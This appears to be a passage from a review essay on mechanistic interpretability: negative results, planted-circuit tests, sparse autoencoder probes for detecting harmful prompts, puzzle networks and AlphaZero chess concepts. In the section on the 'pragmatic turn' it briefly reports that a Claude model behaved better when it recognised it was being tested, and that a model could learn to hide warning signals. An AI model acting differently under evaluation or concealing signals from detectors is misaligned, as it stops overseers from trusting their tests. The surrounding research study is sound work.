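These scores measure how well a method ranks real connections above irrelevant ones, which is not the same as its power. To measure power, a researcher must first decide what counts as finding a circuit, such as recovering 90 per cent of its connections, and then count how many of the planted circuits the method finds by that standard.

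A method's power measured on one network may also not apply to another. Mueller and colleagues used a model with a planted circuit, in which exact patching ranked connections worse than chance. But on the name completion task in GPT-2, the same method found circuits that matched the model more closely than those found by any competing method. Someone who knew only one of these results would badly misjudge a failed search on the other network.

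Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't recover circuits from their small, single-task models won't give faithful results on large ones. That is a sensible presumption, but their own data contain an exception. Their training left the models with very small gradients, which could explain why some gradient-based methods did poorly. Those methods might do better on an ordinary network.

### Power for features and for explanations

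Planted features allow a similar test of sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features in artificial data and gave the autoencoders the right dictionary size and number of active features. When all the features were equally common, one type of autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. Another type recovered only three, though it still accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the data.

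With more realistic frequencies, even the better type found mainly the common features. So a concept's absence from such a dictionary is real evidence that the data doesn't contain it if the concept is common, but almost no evidence if it is rare. This matters for safety because some of the concepts researchers most want to find, such as a plan to deceive, might be active very rarely.

Dictionary size also limits what a negative result shows. The artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* (2026) has 16,384 features, some correlated and some arranged in hierarchies. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the benchmark's dictionaries have only 4,096 entries. Even if every entry matched a different feature perfectly, three-quarters of the features would be missing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to test whether autoencoders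 that recover the true features better also score higher on some of the field's standard benchmarks. If they don't score higher on a given benchmark, a low score on it isn't evidence against an autoencoder.

After a method finds the right parts, researchers must still work out what they do. If the method located 80 per cent of circuits and researchers could explain 60 per cent of those, the power of the whole search would be only 48 per cent.

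People can't work through hundreds of planted circuits, so it is hard to measure how well they explain them, but AI agents can be tested this way. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 planted circuits with 163 components. The agents knew which components mattered, and had to form hypotheses about their roles and test them by intervening. The best agent at classifying components put 79 per cent of them in the right one of five broad categories, and the best at identifying what whole circuits did was right for 83 per cent. The agents were worse at describing components in detail, where the best averaged 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

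The stronger agents usually started with reasonable hypotheses. They more often failed later, because they planned incomplete tests or wrote code that didn't run. For one agent, only 52 per cent of attempts to run code succeeded. These failures came from the agents' lack of skill, and Khan and colleagues could count them. If agents take over more of the searching, researchers could measure how reliably an agent finds planted circuits before drawing conclusions from its failures elsewhere.

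### DeepMind's results on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most influential negative result on sparse autoencoders. They had spent much of the previous year improving these tools without knowing whether they were useful, so they tested them on the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot.

They used a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 test prompts of a different kind. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

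The simple baseline was a linear probe, which adds up the model's activations with learned weights and flags a prompt if the total is high enough. Smith and colleagues compared it with a probe that could use only a few autoencoder features. They expected the second probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe with a few meaningful inputs should have less opportunity than one with thousands of inputs to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

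Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9 per cent of the time. A probe with a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap between single-feature probes and the linear probe.

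Inspecting autoencoder features did help the researchers find a flaw in an early version of the data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could succeed by looking for question marks. The researchers removed this clue, which probably helped the linear probe on the final test. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also reveal problems of this kind.

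This result is of the "no practical gain" kind, and Smith and colleagues were careful about what it meant. They listed four possible explanations:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly.
- It may be a simple combination, but the autoencoder learned the concepts imprecisely.
- The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions.
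- The dictionary may represent misleading clues as clearly as the real ones, so a probe with few features has no reason to prefer the real ones.

They suspected a mixture of causes. Some of the loss clearly came from the autoencoder, because a linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations did slightly worse than one trained on the activations themselves. The information was in the model and easy to read, so the experiment is not evidence that the model lacks a representation of harmful intent.

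The team made autoencoder research a lower priority but kept autoencoders as a tool. They said this experiment alone would not have justified the change. Other groups had also reported disappointing results when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or to steer them, and Kantamneni and colleagues had tested autoencoder probes on many datasets and found that they rarely beat good baselines. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where they outperformed other methods.

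That is a sound use of the updating rule. Each failure was weak evidence by itself, since any one task might have been a poor fit for autoencoders, but the failures covered several kinds of task. Together they supported a decision about how a team should spend its time, but not the much broader claim that networks have no interpretable features.

### A toy model that probably didn't compute in superposition

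*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* looked for a stronger form of superposition, in which a network computes more functions than it has neurons, and concluded that this mechanism was probably absent.

A small network with 50 neurons seemed to do this. It was trained to apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to each of 100 inputs. Each input was usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. Ignoring an active input gives an average squared error of 1/6, so a network that computed ReLU perfectly for 50 inputs and ignored the other 50 would average 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network's error was about 0.06, apparently because it shared its neurons among all 100 functions.

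The study found another explanation for the network's advantage. Because of how the network passed its inputs through, the target for each output accidentally included small amounts of the other inputs, and the network could lower its error by learning this mixture. If this was the source of its advantage, the advantage should grow with the amount of mixing and vanish without it, and it did both. When researchers trained a network with the mixture and then continued training without it, its error immediately rose to at least that of the simple strategy.

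This negative result is much stronger than an ordinary failed search. The evidence for superposition was the low error, and the study found another explanation for that error and tested it. The "probably" in the title still fits, because nobody has fully explained how the trained network works. A hand-built solution based on the mixture behaved similarly to the network but didn't match it exactly.

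The result justified dropping this network as a test case for methods meant to detect computation in superposition, but it didn't show that training can never produce such computation. Later work found that training does produce it in a version of the task that removes the source of the mixture and scores errors by their fourth powers instead of their squares.

Suppose a network can either get one output right and miss another by 1, or miss both by 0.75. The squared errors add up to 1 in the first case and 1.125 in the second, so the loss is lower if the network ignores one output. The fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.63, so the loss is lower if it spreads the error across both. When trained with fourth powers, the 100-input network handled all its inputs about equally well, using a different combination of five to seven neurons for each one.

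### Which searches become papers

Judging a whole field by its record is harder than judging one search, because the published searches aren't a random sample.

Selection effects begin with the choice of task. The success with modular addition shows that training can produce a recognisable algorithm, but it is weak evidence of how often training does so on tasks such as summarising a contract, for which nobody knows a short procedure.

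Selective publication adds a second bias. Imagine that researchers search 100 networks, of which 20 contain a tidy algorithm. With a power of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, they find 12 of the real algorithms and report eight that aren't there. If they publish all 20 successes and only five of the 80 failures, a reader will see an 80 per cent success rate, although only 20 per cent of the networks contain a tidy algorithm. Eight of the 20 published successes will also be false.

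No one knows the real numbers, but there are signs of the problem. Kantamneni and Engels remarked in early 2025 that there were few negative results about the practical use of autoencoders. The positive studies they cited each examined one example in detail, and some compared the autoencoder with weak alternatives. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly misled the researchers at first, then disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline. If they had stopped earlier, they could have published several apparent successes.

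Critics can make the opposite mistake by collecting only failures. A list of disappointments like Hendrycks and Hiscott's is no more representative than a list of successes. Potts answers such critics with examples of interpretability leading to better systems. In 2013, for instance, researchers used a method for visualising networks to design a leading image classifier. The discovery of attention heads that continue repeated sequences later helped others design new kinds of language model.

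These examples refute the claim that interpretability has never been useful. To find out how often it is useful, someone would have to count the attempts as well as the successes. The examples are also weak evidence about whether networks contain recognisable algorithms, since a partial observation can be enough to inspire a better design. Many of the failures that critics list concern practical usefulness, so they don't bear on whether networks contain such algorithms either.

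### The pragmatic turn and the ambitious reply

Later in 2025, Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind announced that they no longer aimed to fully reverse-engineer networks, and they urged most other interpretability researchers to become more pragmatic too. They advised choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

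The main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They didn't need a complete account of the model to do this, and autoencoders worked no better than simple steering.

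The team also argued from its own experience. It had judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features, and later felt that this had taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful. The team acknowledged that researchers might still achieve more ambitious goals with enough time, and that some should keep pursuing them.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares pragmatic methods to finding a bug by making a program print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and together they may be misleading. A debugger, which lets a programmer inspect the program directly, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when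 it's about to fail on a new kind of AI.

Gao says that ambitious research can measure its progress with tests such as causal scrubbing. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest of these tests, which he sees as plenty of room for improvement. As a sign of progress, he points to weight-sparse transformers, which researchers train to be easy to interpret. In these models, about half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a simple behaviour, whereas the 2022 circuit for name completion needed more than two dozen whole attention heads.

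A score of zero is itself a negative result, and it is very weak evidence about a method, because a promising young method and a hopeless one would probably both get zero on a test that demands a nearly complete explanation. Running the same tests on networks with planted algorithms would help, because a score of zero there too would clearly be due to the method.

One critic replied to Gao that full understanding is unattainable, because even a simple answer about a model requires an argument that nothing else in the model changes that answer. The critic added that if the ambitious researchers settle for less, it's unclear how they differ from the pragmatists. Another reader defended the ambitious programme, arguing that developers who train a model against a warning signal may teach it to hide the signal, so simple detectors could stop working when they matter most.

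The two sides disagree less about the evidence than about how to use limited time. Nanda's team doesn't claim to have shown that networks lack recognisable algorithms, and Gao accepts that fully understanding networks might be impossible. The failures so far are a good reason to test any new method against a simple baseline, but a much weaker reason to stop looking for algorithms, because we rarely know how likely a search was to find one.

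### Keeping a record of failures

Better records would make the field's failures more informative. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers could continue to review a study after its publication and attach replications, criticisms, partial findings and negative results too small for a paper of their own. Much of this material already exists but is scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where it is easy to lose.

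Under the proposal, the community would also turn lessons from the platform into guidelines, such as testing a method on a random sample of cases and reporting the failures. A tracking system would record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so if a later study undermined an experiment, readers could see which claims relied on it.

Lan and colleagues use the dispute over group multiplication as their example because both of the conflicting papers had passed peer review. A shared record might have exposed the differences in the two papers' methods sooner, but it wouldn't have replaced the mathematical work that reconciled them. The platform would also be of little use unless many researchers contributed to it.

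Researchers would also need to register each search before they knew its result, or the platform would have the same bias as the journals. They should report how the method performed on comparable networks with and without the mechanism, because an entry that says only "no carry variable found" is almost impossible to use. If the entry added that the method had found the carry in 18 of 20 networks that contained one, and had wrongly reported it in one of 20 that didn't, a reader who started from even odds could lower the probability of a carry to just under 10 per cent.

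## The case for describing mechanisms nobody recognises

Researchers can fail to find the rule they were looking for and still produce a good description of a network. In February 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT posted two puzzles for interpretability researchers, and he reviewed the solutions later that year in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. For each puzzle, he released a small trained network and asked for the program that had labelled its training data. He thought researchers too often picked tasks that suited their methods, and he wanted to test them on tasks they hadn't picked.

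### Two filters in place of a rule

The network in the second puzzle was a one-layer transformer that reads two whole numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and answers 0 or 1. It gets 98.6 per cent of the 113 × 113 possible inputs right. The hidden rule was an odd one. It starts with a total of zero and changes it in four steps:

1. If x² is less than 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² is less than 600√x, subtract 2.
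3. Calculate x^1.5, drop the fraction, find the remainder on division by 8, and add that remainder minus 5.
4. If y is less than 133 − x and the total is below −3, add 5.5.

The label is 0 if the final total is negative and 1 otherwise. For x = 30 and y = 40, the first two steps add 3 and subtract 2. Since 30^1.5 is about 164.3, and 164 leaves remainder 4, the third step subtracts 1. The fourth doesn't apply, so the total is 0 and the label is 1. On a grid with one row for each x, the rule produces regions with curved edges, broken up by irregular horizontal stripes.

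Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the puzzle in about 24 working hours, but they didn't find this rule, and they argued that the network had never learned it. They first fixed the attention at its average values, and the network still gave the same answer 92.9 per cent of the time. This simplified network has two sets of scores, which they call filters. Each filter stores a score for every possible x and every possible y. The network adds the scores for x and y in each filter, and answers 1 only if each total passes its threshold. Suppose (with invented numbers) that x = 30 scores 0.9 on the first filter and −0.2 on the second, that y = 40 scores 0.3 and 0.6, and that both thresholds are 0. The totals are 1.2 and 0.4, so the network answers 1.

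The scores mostly look like compressed memories of the training data, which also give the right label for most nearby points. Four lists of 114 numbers reproduce 91.5 per cent of the full network's answers. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tested their account on the full network with causal scrubbing, swapping activations as the account allowed, accuracy fell only from 98.6 to 94.1 per cent. They didn't regard the missing rule as a loss, because they had set out to learn what the network does and had mostly succeeded.

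Casper partly agreed, and declared the puzzle solved "with an asterisk". But he thought the result undercut the belief that networks perform program induction (finding a compact program behind the data). He also thought it was bad news for "microscope AI", the hope of learning about the world by examining what a network has learned. Studying this network could not reveal the rule, because the network does not contain it.

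One network isn't enough to show how often training finds a program, and the first puzzle had the opposite result. In that puzzle, an image classifier had to output 1 for pictures very similar or very dissimilar to a certain image, and 0 for those in between. It learned to detect both the image and its opposite, which is close to the real rule.

Another researcher later argued that even the second network contains a coherent algorithm. The label changes at most twice along any row, so a person could describe the whole grid by giving each row's pattern and the points where the label changes. This researcher found neurons that push the left end, the right end or the whole of a row towards one label. Four of the 1,024 neurons were enough to match 98.7 per cent of the network's answers. The network might therefore follow an algorithm for the row patterns and interpolate to place the changes.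 If so, both accounts may be roughly right. But there is no known correct description of the network's mechanism to check them against, and passing causal scrubbing doesn't prove the filter account right.

### An argument from prediction

Nobody would have written the two-filter procedure by hand. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's view that it was still worth finding suggests a general argument:

- A correct description of a mechanism predicts what the network will do on new inputs and after interventions.
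- Its predictions don't depend on whether anyone had invented that mechanism before.
- So a description doesn't get its worth from being recognisable.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the worth of a description lies in what it predicts, and most of the objections are about that assumption.

The puzzle network supports the claim about prediction, though less neatly than expected. The hidden rule, which the network never learned, agrees with its answers on 98.6 per cent of inputs. The two directions in its activations that carry the filters give the same answer as the network on 97.4 per cent, so the hidden rule predicts ordinary answers slightly better than the mechanism does.

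The mechanism is more useful than the rule for predicting other behaviour, such as the network's mistakes. The rule can't predict these because by definition it gets those inputs right. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn correctly predicted that the simplified network's mistakes would lie near the filters' thresholds. They also added random numbers to the activations and used the filters to predict the new answers. This worked for small changes but soon failed for larger ones, so even a good description may be correct only within a certain range.

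Casper also noted that the filter account doesn't explain why the network's mistakes cluster along the curved edges of the regions. The row account partly explains this. After the attention layer, a simple readout could recover x every time but y only 78 per cent of the time, so the network has precise information about which row the input is in but only rough information about where along the row the label should change.

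The claim that familiarity makes no difference to prediction also holds up fairly well. Approximate cosets were a new concept when researchers introduced them to explain modular addition, and they led to a correct prediction about how the number of frequencies grows. The heuristics that language models use for arithmetic aren't in any textbook, but they helped researchers predict which prompts the models would do worse on after certain neurons were removed.

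Recognising a mechanism has practical advantages. Someone who recognises merge sort in a program knows that it will work on a list of any length, and roughly how long it will take, because other people have already proved these things. An unfamiliar mechanism has no such literature, and it is harder to find because nobody knows to look for it. But a familiar name can also lead to false predictions. Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle of twelve, and anyone who recognised a clock there would wrongly expect the model to add months by moving round the circle.

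### Image features that people cannot see

Some of the structure that networks use is unfamiliar because people can't perceive it. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that it looks the same to a person, but a classifier now gets it wrong. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many of these mistakes, which researchers had mainly treated as glitches, come from real patterns in the data.

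*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, a feature is useful when y·f(x) is positive on average, because it then tends to point to the right label. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each image. Suppose the average is 0.8 for one feature and 0.1 for another, and the adversary can lower each by 0.3. The first falls to 0.5 and is still useful, while the second falls to −0.2 and tends to point to the wrong label. Ordinary training uses both features because both improve accuracy on ordinary images.

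To find out whether non-robust features are real, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image very slightly until an existing classifier put it in a different class. They then labelled the image as that class. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog, so the whole training set seems mislabelled to a person. They trained new classifiers on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

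| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with the new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with the new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The bottom row is the most convincing because all the dogs in it might be labelled "cat". A classifier that learned what dogs look like from those images would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The actual classifier scored 43.7 per cent, so it must have learned patterns that the altered dogs share with real cats.

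Knowing about these invisible features also helps predict how networks will behave. If different networks learn the same features, an image altered to fool one should often fool the others. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered images, the types that learned most from them were also the easiest to fool with images made to fool the original classifier. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust classifier uses. Ordinary training on those images produced a much more robust network.

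Later papers have narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful non-robust features are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone if they were as useful as ordinary features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

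The 2019 experiments are good evidence that networks use predictive patterns that people don't notice, but the experiments didn't require anyone to describe those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. That seems too strong, because if the suggestion about noses and whiskers is right, some of these features will turn out to have ordinary names once someone looks closely enough.

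### Chess concepts that grandmasters can learn

Chess is a more direct test of whether people can use what is unfamiliar in a network. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human player by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human chess concepts in its activations, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another strong chess network in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They found that its early layers encode concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, compared with between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers. They call the deeper representations alien, though the same concepts might still be there in a form that their test doesn't detect.

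Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts and teach them to people. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers looked for a direction v in its activations that separates the continuation it chooses from worse ones. At every step t, they required

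v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the chosen and the worse continuation. Among the directions that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest total size of entries, which sets most entries to zero.

This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already known. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a given concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. It improved faster than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. A novelty test then kept only those that fitted patterns in AlphaZero's games better than patterns in human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest and left fewer than two in a hundred of the original candidates.

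In one example, the natural move for White is to put a bishop on the square e3, as a grandmaster did. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. This seemingly wasteful detour helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the defence of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would lose.

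Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. They tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
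| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but a simple calculation from these counts gives at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than the reported error implies.

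The study also had no control group, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange, complicated moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the study a proof of concept, though they think such experienced players are less likely to respond to this kind of hint. A second group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would settle the question, much as random positions did for the weaker version of AlphaZero.

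There is some evidence that the concepts also influence AlphaZero's own play. In an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues strengthened a concept's direction in the network's activations and found that this changed how it played. But a direction is only one part of a mechanism. The study doesn't explain how AlphaZero computes any of these concepts or combines them to choose a move.

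### Descriptions too long to use

One objection is that unfamiliar mechanisms may take too long to describe. The filter account is manageable because the network is tiny. Its four lists contain 456 numbers, compared with 12,769 possible inputs. But each list needs an entry for every number the network can take as input, so the lists for a similar network that handles numbers up to a million would be too long for anyone to read.

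This problem is serious, but it comes from the length of a description and has little to do with how familiar the mechanism is. A lookup table is very familiar and can be very long, while an approximate coset is less familiar but takes one line to define. Researchers could therefore judge a description by how much it predicts relative to its length, and apply the argument from prediction only to descriptions that do well on that measure.

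Some long descriptions can also be useful when a machine searches them, and the Alignment Research Center's mechanistic estimates don't need a human reader. This helps anyone who wants to know how often a model will fail, but is much less useful to someone who hoped to learn from the model.

### Prediction without understanding

A person could memorise all 456 numbers, predict the puzzle network's answers quite well, and still have no idea why the number 30 has the score it does. We could reasonably say that this person doesn't understand the network.

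However, the filter account allows more than rote prediction. For instance, it implies that raising one filter's total can't change the answer to 1 while the other total is below its threshold. Casper lists three ways to evaluate an interpretation: use it to make new predictions about interesting inputs, use it to control the network, or replace the network with something simpler built from it. An interpretation that describes an unfamiliar mechanism can pass all three tests. The filters did fairly well as a replacement, with 91.5 per cent agreement.

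It is unclear how well the players understood the chess concepts. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what two puzzles for the same concept have in common, and that their own descriptions may not do the concepts justice. One grandmaster called an idea useful but "not natural". The players' comments suggest that they grasped some of the reasoning, but according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), MIT Technology Review found it hard to judge how fully they understood it. A harder test would be to ask a grandmaster to invent a position where the idea works, then make a small change that spoils it, as removing the pawn from h6 does, and have AlphaZero check the answers.

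The chess study also bears on Casper's doubts about microscope AI. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn described a mechanism but learned nothing about the rule behind the data, while Schut and colleagues seem to have extracted some knowledge without describing the mechanism. Extracting knowledge is evidently separate from describing a mechanism, and it depends on whether the network contains knowledge that people lack. The puzzle network only approximated a rule that its maker already had, whereas AlphaZero plays better than anyone who might study it. It would therefore be a mistake to give up on learning from networks because of the puzzle result.

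### Solutions that physicists cannot follow

Mario Krenn, who researches AI for physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce physics solutions that physicists can no longer understand, probably soon. Newsroom America reports that he calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable because the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles.

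There may already be an example. The German science magazine Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht* describes an AI model that found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors, though nobody understands why it works. Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, considers both answers that people can't understand and answers that they could understand but don't. The detector design could belong to either group, since someone may still explain it.

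The worry has become more pressing as models improve. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of a set of unpublished research problems, collected by two physicists, that take leading people in the field about a day each. This suggests that AI could soon produce results faster than physicists can understand them. It doesn't show that AI has gone beyond what people can follow, because physicists had already solved these problems.

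Krenn's worry shows a limit of the argument from prediction. An engineer who wants a more sensitive detector may be satisfied with a design that works for unknown reasons, but a physicist who wants to understand nature needs a description that is comprehensible as well as accurate. The description doesn't have to be recognisable, though. Physicists learned the mathematics of the first version of quantum mechanics, which Werner Heisenberg proposed in 1925, even though it was strange to most of them at first.

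Krenn thinks that tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable chunks. For a detector, physicists could remove one component at a time in a simulation and measure the change in sensitivity. This is much like ablation in a network and has the same weakness, because components may matter only in combination. Interpreting the AI model that produced the design might not help, since a correct account of how the model searched for good designs could still not explain why this one detects gravitational waves so well.

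Teaching by example is another possibility. Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the chess study, wants to use it to pass on at least some of what networks learn. But as Newsroom America notes, science has no obvious equivalent of a chess puzzle, and scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they couldn't fully explain to their colleagues. Detector design might be a good place to try teaching by example, because a simulation can score any proposal. Researchers could show physicists a set of AI designs, ask them to improve some new ones, and compare their results with those of a group that had studied only conventional designs.
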